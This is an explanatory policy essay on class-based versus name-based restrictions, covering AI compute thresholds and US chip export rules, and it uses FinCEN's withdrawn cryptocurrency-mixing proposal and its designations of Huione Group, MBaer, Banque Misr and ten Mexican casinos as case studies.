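# Class-based restrictions on AI activity versus rules naming specific AI actors

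## What is a class-based restriction?

A class-based restriction is a legal rule that applies to every activity or actor meeting stated criteria, without naming anyone. For example, a rule might say "No one may rent out more than X computing power to firms based in country Y." A named designation instead applies to a specific person, firm or product that a regulator has identified by name, as in "No one may rent computing power to firm Z." A government worried about what firm Z might do with rented computers could write either rule, and if Z is based in Y, either would stop it from renting at scale. The two rules have different effects when firm Z renames itself, when a new firm opens in country Y, or when a harmless firm in Y wants to rent the same machines.

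Financial regulators have used both class-based restrictions and rules naming specific actors for decades, and the US government now applies both to AI. Since 19 November 2026, anyone selling advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a US licence if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security regulation that set this requirement, identifies those companies by where they are headquartered. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties individually.

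### Some AI and export-control vocabulary

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers from data, and developers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A compute threshold is a number of operations that triggers a legal rule, such as the 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) in California's and New York's AI safety statutes.

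After training a model, the developer has to decide who gets the weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Many companies therefore keep the weights and sell access through an online interface. The model runs on the company's machines, customers receive only its answers, and the company can cut off a customer at any time.

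A firm that wants to train a model can similarly buy chips or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, calls renting "remote access", in which the customer never receives the hardware. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which regulators can add up over a whole building. TPP measures how fast the hardware can work, while operations count the work done, so a cluster with a tenth of the TPP can in principle finish the same training run in ten times as long.

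An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad. An exporter may need one because of the item, the destination or the recipient. The Entity List imposes licence requirements based on the recipient. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), officials may list a party when they have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

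### Three choices

Arguments about how to regulate AI tend to conflate three choices. The first is whether to restrict conduct, such as training a model above a certain size, or an actor, whatever that actor is doing. The second is whether to identify the target by criteria or by name. The third is whether the target itself must comply or a gatekeeper must, meaning an intermediary such as a bank or cloud provider that has to carry out the restriction on its customers. The choices are independent, so most combinations are possible.

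| Rule | Conduct or actor? | Criteria or name? | Who must obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one may rent out more than X computing power to firms based in country Y | Conduct, for one class of customer | Criteria | Gatekeeper |
| No one may rent computing power to firm Z | Actor | Name | Gatekeeper |
| Anyone training a model with more than X operations must file a safety plan | Conduct | Criteria | Target |
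| Every AI developer with revenue above X must file a safety plan | Actor | Criteria | Target |
| Firm Z may not train a model with more than X operations | Conduct | Name | Target |

The revenue rule in the fourth row is class-based because it names no company. People group it with blacklists because it applies to companies. A developer whose revenue rises above the threshold next year will be covered without any official having to identify it, and will stop being covered if its revenue drops back below.

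Part of the confusion comes from the word "entity", which writers use in different ways. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) uses "entity-based regulation" for a proposal that relies entirely on criteria. Its sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018), the term means the power of a US council of financial regulators to designate individual firms by name for stricter supervision. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), written for the Bank for International Settlements, it means a constraint on a combination of activities at the level of the whole firm, rather than on a single activity.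 By that definition, a cap on every bank's total borrowing is entity-based, though it singles out no bank.

An argument for regulating developers leaves open whether a rule should name them or cover every company above a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for focusing on the developer because some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might guard an algorithmic secret badly, or fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems. If they are right, a rule about training runs will miss those dangers. They put the number of US firms at the frontier at five to ten, and with a class that small, the practical difference between setting criteria and listing firms becomes small. A drafter could even write criteria that only one firm meets, which would be a class-based rule in form but would in effect name that firm.

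The effect of a restriction also depends on who must obey it, though this choice gets less attention. A limit on how much anyone may borrow against a house restricts conduct by criteria, but it may bind only banks. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2023), a policy brief on the same framework, notes that this leaves room for arbitrage, because the borrower can go to a lender who is not a bank. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the US Treasury act against a foreign bank or a class of transactions by imposing duties on gatekeepers, in this case US financial institutions. The November 2026 chip rule similarly targets Chinese AI developers but puts the duty on chip sellers and data-centre operators, who must find out who their customers are and who owns them.

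### Hybrid rules

A hybrid rule combines general criteria with a power to name particular models or parties. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold, but the European Commission can also designate individual models below it based on their capabilities. Sexton points out that the California and New York statutes have no explicit equivalent. The chip rule is also a hybrid. It requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies in the restricted class, and it counts linked data centres together so that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the load. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau can also tell one party that particular items present an unacceptable risk and now need a licence. Export lawyers call such a notice an is-informed letter.

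The chip rule is not purely class-based, because it names country Y. If country Y is China, for example, the rule is a designation as far as the Chinese government is concerned. For companies it is a class rule, because no official has to identify any of them, and a firm whose parent moves to another country may leave the class. Most real criteria include a name somewhere, so it helps to ask who is being named before deciding which sort of rule it is.

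### Rules, orders and who gets heard

US administrative law has long distinguished between rules and orders. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies government procedure, gives the standard account. A rule has future effect and usually applies generally. For most rules, the issuing agency must publish a proposal, let interested people comment, and publish the final text, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. Orders, which include licensing decisions, settle the rights of particular parties.

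The U.S. Supreme Court gave the reasoning in 1915, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*. Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and an owner complained that it had received no hearing. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule covers more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice, and their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule. He distinguished an earlier case about a Denver street-paving tax, which fell on a relatively small number of owners, each on individual grounds, who therefore had a right to a hearing.

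It is only roughly true that classes get public comment and named parties get a hearing. The statutory definition of a rule, as printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers statements of "general or particular applicability", so an agency can write a rule about a single company. The Act also prescribes almost no procedure for informal orders, which ACUS calls by far the most prevalent form of government action.

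The match is even weaker in export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security can issue final rules without prior notice and comment, a power it cites in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The chip rule took effect on the day of publication, and the comment period runs until January 2027. Additions to the Entity List are also published as rules. Classes and named actors are therefore restricted through much the same procedure, and the people affected have no guaranteed chance to comment first.

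A restriction can also have no published criteria. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of the most advanced ("frontier") models on unspecified grounds, while three states had passed general statutes. A developer can read a statute to work out whether the law applies to it, which it cannot do with an unwritten standard.

### Where the line misses

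Every law sorts people into those it covers and those it does not. *Equal Protection of the Laws*, an encyclopedia article, credits Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek with showing that a ban on all such sorting would be a ban on legislation. It is more useful to object that a law draws the line in the wrong place. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that does not pose the targeted risk and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that does, and it can easily be both.

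Ball and Ramakrishnan give one example of a class that covers too much and one of a class that covers too little. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on things like employment. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business posting a job advert on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would almost certainly have excluded o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released around the same time that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

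Both errors come from using a proxy. Training compute is a decent one in several respects. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as relatively easy to define and verify, strongly correlated with what a given type of model can do, and expensive enough that a high threshold exempts small developers. But a proxy can become less reliable over time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) ties the appeal of compute-based rules to a period when scale drove progress and regulators could follow it by tracking chips and energy. Drafters can narrow a class that is too wide by adding exemptions. The chip rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

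Rules that name specific actors can also cover too much or too little. The restriction applies even to a firm's dealings that nobody objects to. For example, JSC Integral, a company on the Entity List, is involved with the International Space Station, and an exporter who wants to supply it without a licence has to fit within a narrow exception. More seriously, a firm can change its name. Names are precise but easy to abandon, while criteria cover newcomers automatically but also catch actors they weren't aimed at. Developers can evade criteria too, for instance by keeping a training run just under the threshold.

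The Entity List is an example of a regulator trying to combine the advantages of naming companies and restricting a class. Under the long-standing approach of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), listing a company also covered its foreign branches, even those trading under another name, but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries unless officials listed them too. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) recounts that some companies responded by forming new affiliates, which BIS repeatedly had to add through further rules. In September 2025, BIS changed its approach so that any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties would automatically face the same restrictions.

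The rule turned a list of names into a list of small classes, and left exporters with much of the work of identifying who was covered. Sellers had been able to check a customer against a published list. Because that list was no longer complete, they now had to trace the customer's owners as well, and were liable even for honest mistakes. A seller that could not establish the ownership share had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. The Bureau conceded that this might take more time and money than screening names, especially where ownership is private. It also warned that a significant minority stake was a red flag, presumably because a listed company could avoid the rule by holding only 49 percent of a subsidiary. The Bureau suspended the rule in November 2025, after about six weeks, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. In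 the meantime, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary is not restricted unless it is named on the list itself.

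## How does a regulator restrict a class of financial transactions?

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law in October 2001, lets the US Treasury act against four kinds of target: a jurisdiction outside the United States, a financial institution operating outside the United States, a class of transactions within or involving a foreign jurisdiction, and a type of account. Treasury names the jurisdiction or institution it acts against. Restrictions on a class of transactions or a type of account are class-based, so Treasury has to define what they cover.

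For about two decades, Treasury used Section 311 only against targets it named. According to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, it first used the section against a class of transactions in October 2023, when it proposed a rule on cryptocurrency "mixing". It withdrew the proposal in October 2026, before any institution had to file a report under it.

### The finding

The Secretary of the Treasury has delegated the Section 311 power to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the department's anti-money-laundering bureau. FinCEN must first find that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that the target is "of primary money laundering concern". This is a modest standard, because the bureau does not have to prove that anyone laundered money or that the target meant to help. The statute defines several banking terms but not "primary money laundering concern" or "class of transactions",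 so FinCEN decides where a class begins and ends.

Before making the finding, FinCEN must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. It must also consider whatever information it thinks relevant. For a country, the factors Congress suggested include bank secrecy for non-residents, the quality of bank supervision, official corruption, and the volume of transactions compared with the size of the economy. For an institution, a class of transactions or a type of account, the three suggested factors are how far criminals use it to launder money, how far people use it for legitimate business, and how far action would guard against financial crime.

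Legitimate use is much harder to judge for a class of transactions than for a bank. An investigator can examine a bank's accounts, but nobody has a list of the people who make a certain class of transaction, and they may have nothing in common except the way they move money. Congress required FinCEN to consider legitimate use but did not say how much legitimate use would rule out a finding.

### The special measures

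After making a finding, FinCEN can choose one or more special measures. It must consult again, this time with the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the other banking regulators, the Secretary of State, and the securities, commodities and credit union regulators. It must also consider whether other countries have acted, what the measure would cost US institutions relative to their competitors, whether it would disrupt the payment system or legitimate business, and how it would affect national security and foreign policy.

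| Special measure | What FinCEN can make US financial institutions do | Which targets it can apply to |
|---|---|---|
| One | Keep records or file reports on transactions, singly or in total | All four kinds |
| Two | Take reasonable steps to learn who really owns US accounts held by foreign persons | All four kinds |
| Three | Identify the customers who use a foreign bank's payable-through account | Countries, institutions, classes of transactions |
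| Four | Identify the customers who use a foreign bank's correspondent account | Countries, institutions, classes of transactions |
| Five | Refuse to open or keep such accounts, or keep them only on conditions | Countries, institutions, classes of transactions |

A bank holds a correspondent account for a foreign bank so that the foreign bank can receive deposits and make payments. A payable-through account lets the foreign bank's own customers do their banking through it. Suppose a bank in country Y has no US branch and makes its dollar payments through an account at a bank in New York. Under measure five, FinCEN can make the New York bank close the account. The bank in country Y receives no order and breaks no rule by operating as before, but it can no longer make dollar payments through that account. The other four measures likewise put the duty on US institutions and not on the target.

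Measure five is more drastic when applied to a class of transactions than to a single bank, because US banks would have to refuse or restrict the account of any foreign bank through which the transactions might pass. If the transactions were common, a rule that named no one could cut off many banks.

Congress set some limits on how fast FinCEN can act. FinCEN can impose measures one to four by order, but it must publish a proposed rule at the same time, and the order expires after 120 days unless a final rule replaces it. Measure five always requires a regulation. Treasury must notify two congressional committees within ten days of acting. If someone challenges a finding in court, the government can show classified evidence to the judge alone.

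FinCEN also cannot restrict a class of transactions that take place wholly inside the United States. Officials can look up a named bank's foreign link once, but whoever carries out a restriction on a class has to establish the link for each transaction, which turned out to be awkward for cryptocurrency.

### The case against mixing

Most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger called a blockchain. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but anyone who connects an address with a person can read that person's payments, past and future. Mixers are services that hide where coins came from. In a simple one, ten people each pay in one coin, and each later withdraws one coin to a new address. An observer sees ten deposits and ten withdrawals but can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal.

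FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) found that mixing within or involving a foreign jurisdiction was a class of transactions of primary money laundering concern. ("Convertible virtual currency" is FinCEN's term for cryptocurrency and similar substitutes for money.) The evidence that criminals used mixers was strong. In March 2022, hackers controlled by North Korea stole almost $620 million in a single theft and laundered proceeds through at least two mixers, Blender.io and Tornado Cash. According to the latest analysis FinCEN cited, North Korean hackers put more than 65 percent of the cryptocurrency they stole through mixers, up from 21 percent in 2019. Another analysis found that addresses tied to crime sent nearly 10 percent of their funds to mixers, while no other type of source sent more than 0.3 percent.

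The evidence about everyone else was weaker. FinCEN examined ten large mixers that had together handled more than $20 billion. About 33 percent of deposits came from sources it considered high-risk, and 13 percent came from known illicit activity. By a separate estimate, illicit sources accounted for 10 percent of the $11.5 billion that went through mixers in 2021 and 24 percent of the $7.8 billion in 2022. Most of the money had no known link to crime, but FinCEN thought the true criminal share was higher because the reports it receives capture only part of the activity.

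FinCEN accepted that people have good reasons to mix, such as living under a repressive government. It conceded that it could not say how much mixing was legitimate, because mixing hides the information needed to find out. The argument was somewhat circular, because FinCEN wanted reports partly to understand the risk but could require them only after finding that the risk was serious enough. It decided to act, on the ground that some legitimate use did not outweigh the danger.

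A second gap, which mattered more in the end, is that almost all of these percentages describe mixers, the services people use to hide a transaction trail, while the proposed rule covered mixing, which FinCEN defined much more widely. FinCEN acknowledged in a footnote that the 2022 estimate counted only mixers, but called the findings instructive anyway.

### What counted as mixing

FinCEN defined mixing as facilitating cryptocurrency transactions "in a manner that obfuscates the source, destination, or amount involved", whatever protocol or service a person used. It then gave six examples:

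1. pooling cryptocurrency from several people, wallets, addresses or accounts
2. using code to coordinate or manipulate the structure of a transaction
3. splitting a sum and sending it through a series of independent transactions
4. creating single-use wallets, addresses or accounts and sending funds through them in a series of independent transactions
5. exchanging one type of cryptocurrency or other digital asset for another
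6. facilitating delays that users set themselves

The examples followed the words "such as", so other techniques could also count. FinCEN defined a "mixer" as "any person, group, service, code, tool, or function that facilitates CVC mixing". It admitted that the definition was relatively broad but said the nature of mixing required it.

Launderers use every technique on the list. A long run of single-use wallets is called a "peel chain" because a little money peels off at each step, and swapping between currencies to lose a pursuer is called "chain hopping". But many people with nothing to launder use these techniques too. Many Bitcoin wallets create a new address for each incoming payment by default because the ledger is public, and people often swap currencies because they want to own a different one.

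FinCEN's explanation of the techniques was narrower than the text it proposed to enact. The introduction described peel chains as "unnatural transactions" with the purpose or effect of obscuring where funds came from or went. The definition omitted the word "unnatural" and the explanation that chain hopping involves converting a currency before moving the funds to another service.

A defender of the proposal could fairly read the opening words as a limit, since they count a swap as mixing only if it "obfuscates" something. But those words describe what a transaction does, regardless of why anyone made it. A swap that moves value onto a different blockchain makes tracing harder even if the owner never thought about tracing. An exchange deciding whether to report it would have to guess how FinCEN read the definition.

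FinCEN also had to write an exemption because the definition was so broad. Cryptocurrency exchanges routinely pool their customers' coins in shared accounts, which is the first technique on the list. The proposal exempted internal processes at banks, brokers and money services businesses, provided they kept records of where funds came from and went, and gave those records to the authorities when the law required it. An institution unsure whether another firm's processes qualified was supposed to report.

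### What institutions would have reported

The duty would have applied to any US financial institution that dealt directly in cryptocurrency. "Financial institution" legally includes banks, casinos and telegraph companies, but cryptocurrency exchanges would have done most of the reporting. A bank that only wired dollars to a customer who had sold coins on an exchange would not have had to file a report.

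An exchange would have had to report any transaction it knew, suspected or had reason to suspect involved mixing with a foreign link, within 30 days of first detecting it. FinCEN wanted the report to include the amount and type of cryptocurrency, the mixer if known, the wallet addresses of the mixer and the customer, the date, the transaction's unique identifier on the blockchain, the associated IP addresses and time stamps, and a narrative of what the exchange had observed. The exchange would also have supplied the customer's full name, date of birth, home or business address, email address, and taxpayer number or a substitute such as a passport number.

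The reporting requirement had no minimum amount. A customer might receive $20 of bitcoin from a friend abroad, pass it through a single-use wallet, swap it for another currency and deposit the result at a US exchange. If the exchange had reason to suspect that these steps obscured the source, it would have had to send the government a report with the customer's name and taxpayer number, even if the $20 was a birthday gift, which the exchange would have no way of knowing.

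FinCEN thought this was tolerable because exchanges already had to check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity, and they had most of the information on file. They would not have needed to question the other party or search through old transactions. The reports would have been confidential, like those that banks already file about wire transfers. FinCEN expected the cost to be proportionate, though it asked the public whether the cost might exceed $177 million a year.

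### Why FinCEN chose reporting

FinCEN considered the other four measures and rejected them. Measure two would have shown who owned certain accounts but not who took part in a mixing transaction. Measures three to five all apply to correspondent and payable-through accounts. Cryptocurrency moves outside that system, so when people pool coins on a blockchain, there is no bank account that FinCEN could order closed. FinCEN chose reporting partly because of these limits in Section 311 and partly, it said, to preserve lawful privacy.

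Reporting could still have worked as a deterrent. Skadden's *FinCEN Proposes To Designate Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) explained that FinCEN usually combines measure one with measure five, so reporting on its own looked lenient, but it expected many financial institutions to look for ways to avoid any involvement with mixing. An exchange that has to file a detailed report on every deposit linked to mixing may decide to refuse those deposits. The proposal placed no duty on mixers, but it could still hurt them if their customers could not cash out.

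FinCEN also considered a rule limited to particular actors, namely Hamas, ISIS and groups backed by North Korea. It concluded that exchanges usually could not tell whether North Korea was behind a transaction, and that any rule limited to particular actors would have the same problem. This is the best argument for using a class here, because a rule that names actors depends on exchanges being able to recognise them, which mixing is designed to prevent.

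Class-based rules are limited for the same reason. If an exchange can't tell a North Korean hacker from someone who wants privacy, a rule based on the transactions will cover both. FinCEN answered that investigators could tell them apart afterwards, using information that no exchange has. That may well be right, but it requires collecting reports on all the ordinary users first.

### Objections

Industry groups had until January 2024 to comment, and much of the criticism concerned scope. In a later statement quoted by The Block, the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center called the definition "extraordinarily broad" and said it covered techniques ordinary users rely on for privacy. Others said it also covered routine swaps, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026).

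Coinbase, a large US exchange, objected to the lack of a dollar threshold. It argued that the rule would produce bulk reports of transactions that nobody found suspicious. Existing law already required exchanges to report suspicious activity. The proposal kept that duty and added a duty to report transactions because of their form, even if an exchange had looked at them and found them harmless.

FinCEN had used thresholds in a separate December 2020 proposal on transactions with self-hosted wallets, which people control themselves without an exchange. It would have required records above $3,000 and reports above $10,000, adding together transactions within 24 hours. A threshold was harder to apply to mixing because the listed techniques included splitting a large sum into small ones. Adding up a customer's transactions would have helped, though a launderer could spread the money over several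 accounts.

The foreign link was also hard to establish for some transactions. FinCEN had good grounds for saying that mixers operate abroad, because police had shut down or investigated them in several countries, none had registered with FinCEN, and many hid the location of their servers. But it accepted that other forms of mixing also take place inside the United States. If a person moves coins through five of their own wallets, it is hard to say which country the transactions are in. FinCEN asked commenters how institutions could readily identify a foreign link when no mixer was involved.

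The Blockchain Association (2024), a trade group, also argued that FinCEN had broken the Administrative Procedure Act by relying on non-public information, which commenters could not check. It warned that the rule would stigmatise legitimate activity and push illicit transactions abroad, as reported in Blockworks' *Coinbase, Blockchain Association challenge FinCEN’s proposed mixer crackdown*. A move abroad is plausible, since exchanges outside US law would have had no duty to report, and FinCEN knew of no other country with a similar requirement.

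### The withdrawal

The finding stood for nearly three years without a special measure. During that time, the government's view of mixers softened. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, after losing in court. In July 2025, a presidential working group on digital assets wrote that lawful users may use mixers for financial privacy, and recommended that Treasury consider what to do with the proposal.

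The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (March 2026) gave examples of information that people might reasonably want to keep off a public ledger, including their wealth, business payments and charitable donations. It also described North Korean hackers swapping stolen coins, mixing them, collecting them in self-hosted wallets, mixing them again and moving them between blockchains before cashing out. FinCEN had listed several of these techniques.

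FinCEN (2026) announced on 5 October that it was withdrawing its mixing proposal and the self-hosted wallet proposal. In its press release, it said that it had considered the comments and was acting as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and an effort to make digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose". According to The Block, the bureau explained more specifically in its notice for the Federal Register that it had taken account of comments that its "expansive definition" of mixing could discourage lawful transactions and require institutions to file a great many reports. It also withdrew the 2023 finding, so mixing is no longer officially a class of transactions of primary money laundering concern.

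FinCEN still believes that criminals use mixers to hinder investigations. It will keep watching them for "indicia of money laundering, terrorist financing, or other illicit finance activity" (quoted in National Law Review), and it may act again. Existing duties remain, so an exchange must still report a suspicious deposit from a mixer. *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule* (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026) notes that the stated reasons concern the rule's scope and cost, not the risk of money laundering.

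It is hard to know how much the definition contributed to the withdrawal. The administration was friendly to the industry and was looking for rules to remove. On the same day, FinCEN also withdrew the self-hosted wallet proposal, which had dollar thresholds and a more precise trigger. FinCEN might have withdrawn a proposal with a tighter definition of mixing too, but it could not have given the same main reason.

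### The proposed sixth special measure

According to Live Bitcoin News' *Treasury Backs Crypto Mixer Privacy in 2026 Report* (2026), Treasury has meanwhile recommended in the March report that Congress add a "sixth special measure" to Section 311, which would let Treasury block certain transfers of digital assets or impose conditions on them. This new measure would fill a gap FinCEN faced in 2023, when every measure stronger than reporting depended on a type of bank account that cryptocurrency does not use.

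The statute had five measures when Treasury made the request, and Congress appears not to have added a sixth since. Congress has granted a similar power for a narrower purpose. The U.S. Code's *Designation of transactions of sanctioned persons as of primary money laundering concern* lets Treasury act by order against foreign institutions, classes of transactions and types of account connected with illicit opioid trafficking, including by prohibiting certain transfers of funds. In principle, Treasury could therefore already ban a class of cryptocurrency transfers if it can tie that class to opioid trafficking.

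A sixth measure would make errors in the definition more serious. If FinCEN's 2023 definition had covered a harmless swap, the result would have been an unnecessary form, but if Treasury used the same definition to block transfers, the customer's money would not arrive.

### Where FinCEN could have drawn the line

The bureau had the legal power to restrict a class of transactions and good evidence about one group of services, but it defined the class by techniques that both criminals and ordinary users rely on. A narrower rule could have covered only services that pool strangers' funds to hide the trail. Nearly all its figures were about such services. But launderers could switch to other techniques, as ransomware gangs already had by early 2021, when they were chain hopping and avoiding reused wallets.

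The exemption for exchanges suggests another way to define the restricted class. FinCEN was willing to let an exchange pool its customers' coins if it kept records and produced them on request, so the bureau was evidently worried about pooling that left no record for investigators, not pooling itself. It could have defined the class as services that pool funds and cannot, or will not, say whose funds they are. Treasury's March 2026 report similarly notes that mixers which take custody of funds must already register and keep records, and could be a useful source for investigators if they complied. This definition would not settle what to do about mixers that consist only of software, where there may be nobody to keep the records.

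A rule that names a specific actor also needs a definition. In June 2026, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposed adding another company and the term "successor entity" to a designation already in force. That amendment builds on an existing finding, but FinCEN withdrew its finding on mixing along with the rule. To restrict mixing, it would have to repeat the consultations and reconsider the question of legitimate use.

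## What happens when financial regulators name institutions instead?

FinCEN's description of money launderers who mix cryptocurrency also fit many people who were not laundering money. Naming the target avoids this problem, because a rule that names a Cambodian payments company does not cover people who only want privacy. But a named company can respond by changing its name. Since 2025, FinCEN has named a conglomerate that did this and banks that could not easily do so, and has written two "classes" based on names.

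### Huione

Huione Group is a financial conglomerate run from Phnom Penh. In its June 2026 proposal, FinCEN (2026) described the group's three main parts as the payments company Huione Pay, the cryptocurrency exchange Huione Crypto, and an illicit online marketplace. Huione's customers included the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking organisation, and Southeast Asian gangs that run cryptocurrency investment scams. The parent did not appear to be registered as a business anywhere. Its parts shared cryptocurrency infrastructure, so outsiders had trouble telling which part had handled a payment. FinCEN therefore treated the whole group as a single financial institution.

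The group was changing names before FinCEN acted. In October 2024, after a run of bad press, its marketplace changed its name from Huione Guarantee to Haowang Guarantee. Two months later, it announced that it was buying a stake in another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee. In March 2025, Cambodia's central bank revoked Huione Pay's licence.

On 5 May 2025, FinCEN published its finding that the group was of primary money laundering concern and proposed to bar US institutions from holding correspondent accounts for it. Within days Huione Pay was taking down its signs, although an employee told a journalist it was "operating as usual". Telegram, the messaging app that hosted the marketplace, shut the group's channels. Haowang Guarantee announced that it was closing and sent its customers to Tudou. In June H-Pay, a company incorporated the year before, appeared on the central bank's list of licensed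 payment firms.

FinCEN's final rule came out on 16 October 2025, more than five months after the proposal. It covered "all subsidiaries, branches, and offices" of Huione Group that operate as a financial institution outside the United States, and named Haowang Guarantee, Huione Pay and Huione Crypto. By November, H-Pay signs hung on Huione Pay's headquarters and several of its branches, and a journalist who called a Huione Pay hotline was told to use the H-Pay app. The new name did little to hide the link to Huione. After a run on H-Pay in December, a note for depositors on the headquarters door described a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan".

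FinCEN considers H-Pay a component of Huione Group. If that is right, the October rule arguably covered it already. But US banks have to carry out the rule, and a bank that screens for the names in the text will not stop a payment from H-Pay Service PLC. Cambodia's central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026, and FinCEN expected the business to move again. In June, FinCEN proposed to add H-Pay by name, together with "any successor entity".

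Under the proposed definition, a successor is "any person that replaces Huione Group" by "acquiring its assets, in whole or in part", by "carrying out the affairs of Huione Group under a new name", or both. A company FinCEN has never heard of can meet these criteria. The rule would name Huione, but would also cover a small class of companies defined by their relationship to it.

It is not obvious who belongs to that class. If a respectable Cambodian bank bought Huione Pay's old branches in a liquidation and took over the customers, a cautious US bank might treat it as Huione because it had acquired part of the assets and continued some of the business. By contrast, FinCEN believes that Tudou Guarantee absorbed Haowang Guarantee, which sounds like succession, yet the proposed text names H-Pay and leaves Tudou out.

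FinCEN's explanation of its proposed regulation says a successor can replace the group "or any Component thereof", but the regulation itself omits those words. H-Pay replaced one component, Huione Pay, so the omission could matter for the next company that replaces a component.

Adding a name costs little. FinCEN estimated that adding H-Pay would take each of about 129 affected institutions four hours, for a total of roughly $64,000 in the first year. It could not estimate how often new successors would appear, so it assumed a 50 percent chance in each later year. The estimate also assumes that FinCEN will find each successor and tell the banks. But the definition covers successors even if FinCEN does not, and FinCEN wrote only that it "may" publish future name changes. A bank could therefore be holding an account for an unannounced successor, much as a chip exporter under the suspended affiliates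 rule could be selling to an unlisted subsidiary.

### Naming a bank

Huione could move to a new company partly because its customers were willing to follow. The administrators of one Cambodian scam compound reportedly made H-Pay the mandatory payment platform there. A conventional bank has a harder time moving because it depends on a licence, depositors and relationships with other banks that are all tied to its name.

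FinCEN proposed to cut off one such bank, MBaer Merchant Bank AG of Switzerland, at the end of February 2026. The proposal would require US institutions to take reasonable steps not to process foreign banks' transactions that involve MBaer, and to check their foreign correspondent accounts for such transactions (Federal Register, 2026). Because the proposal named a single bank, FinCEN did not need to define a technique or a kind of customer, and a compliance officer could add the name to screening software the same day.

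Naming an institution can also have an effect before a rule is final. FinCEN publishes its finding together with the proposed rule, so every bank that deals with the target learns at once that the US government considers the target a money laundering concern. Those banks can close its accounts without waiting for the final rule. This is an advantage over a class rule, where banks first have to work out who is in the class.

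The bureau used the same method in August 2026 against the UAE operation of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate Banque Misr UAE as a Primary Money Laundering*, FinCEN estimated that between 2024 and 2026 the operation processed about $1.8 billion for 103 companies linked to Iranian "shadow banking". FinCEN acknowledged that the bank probably had legitimate business too. The central banks of the UAE and Egypt were reportedly coordinating a response to the proposal.

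FinCEN limited that proposal to five Banque Misr branches in the UAE. A regulator that names its target can restrict specific parts of an institution, but the restriction affects all the customers of those parts. An honest importer with an account at one of the five branches would lose access to dollars through that account, just as the front companies would.

### Ten casinos as a "class"

In November 2025, FinCEN combined the two approaches by defining a class of transactions with a list of names. In its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Transactions Involving Ten Mexican Gambling Establishments*, the bureau found that transactions involving ten casinos were a class of transactions of primary money laundering concern. Three companies own the casinos, and FinCEN believes that a single criminal group ultimately controls them.

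FinCEN's evidence concerned more than $2 million in illicit payments between 2017 and 2024 that benefited the Sinaloa Cartel, a Mexican drug-trafficking organisation. A cartel affiliate told the casinos' managers to deposit no more than 90,000 pesos (about $4,350) at a time and not to make deposits on consecutive days, so that banks would not block the accounts.

The definition lists the ten casinos and their cities, plus any subsidiaries, branches and offices, so it would not cover an unrelated casino that laundered money in exactly the same way. FinCEN asked that the rule remain in force for the other casinos if a court struck out one of them. That request would make little sense for mixing, where the class had no listed members to strike out.

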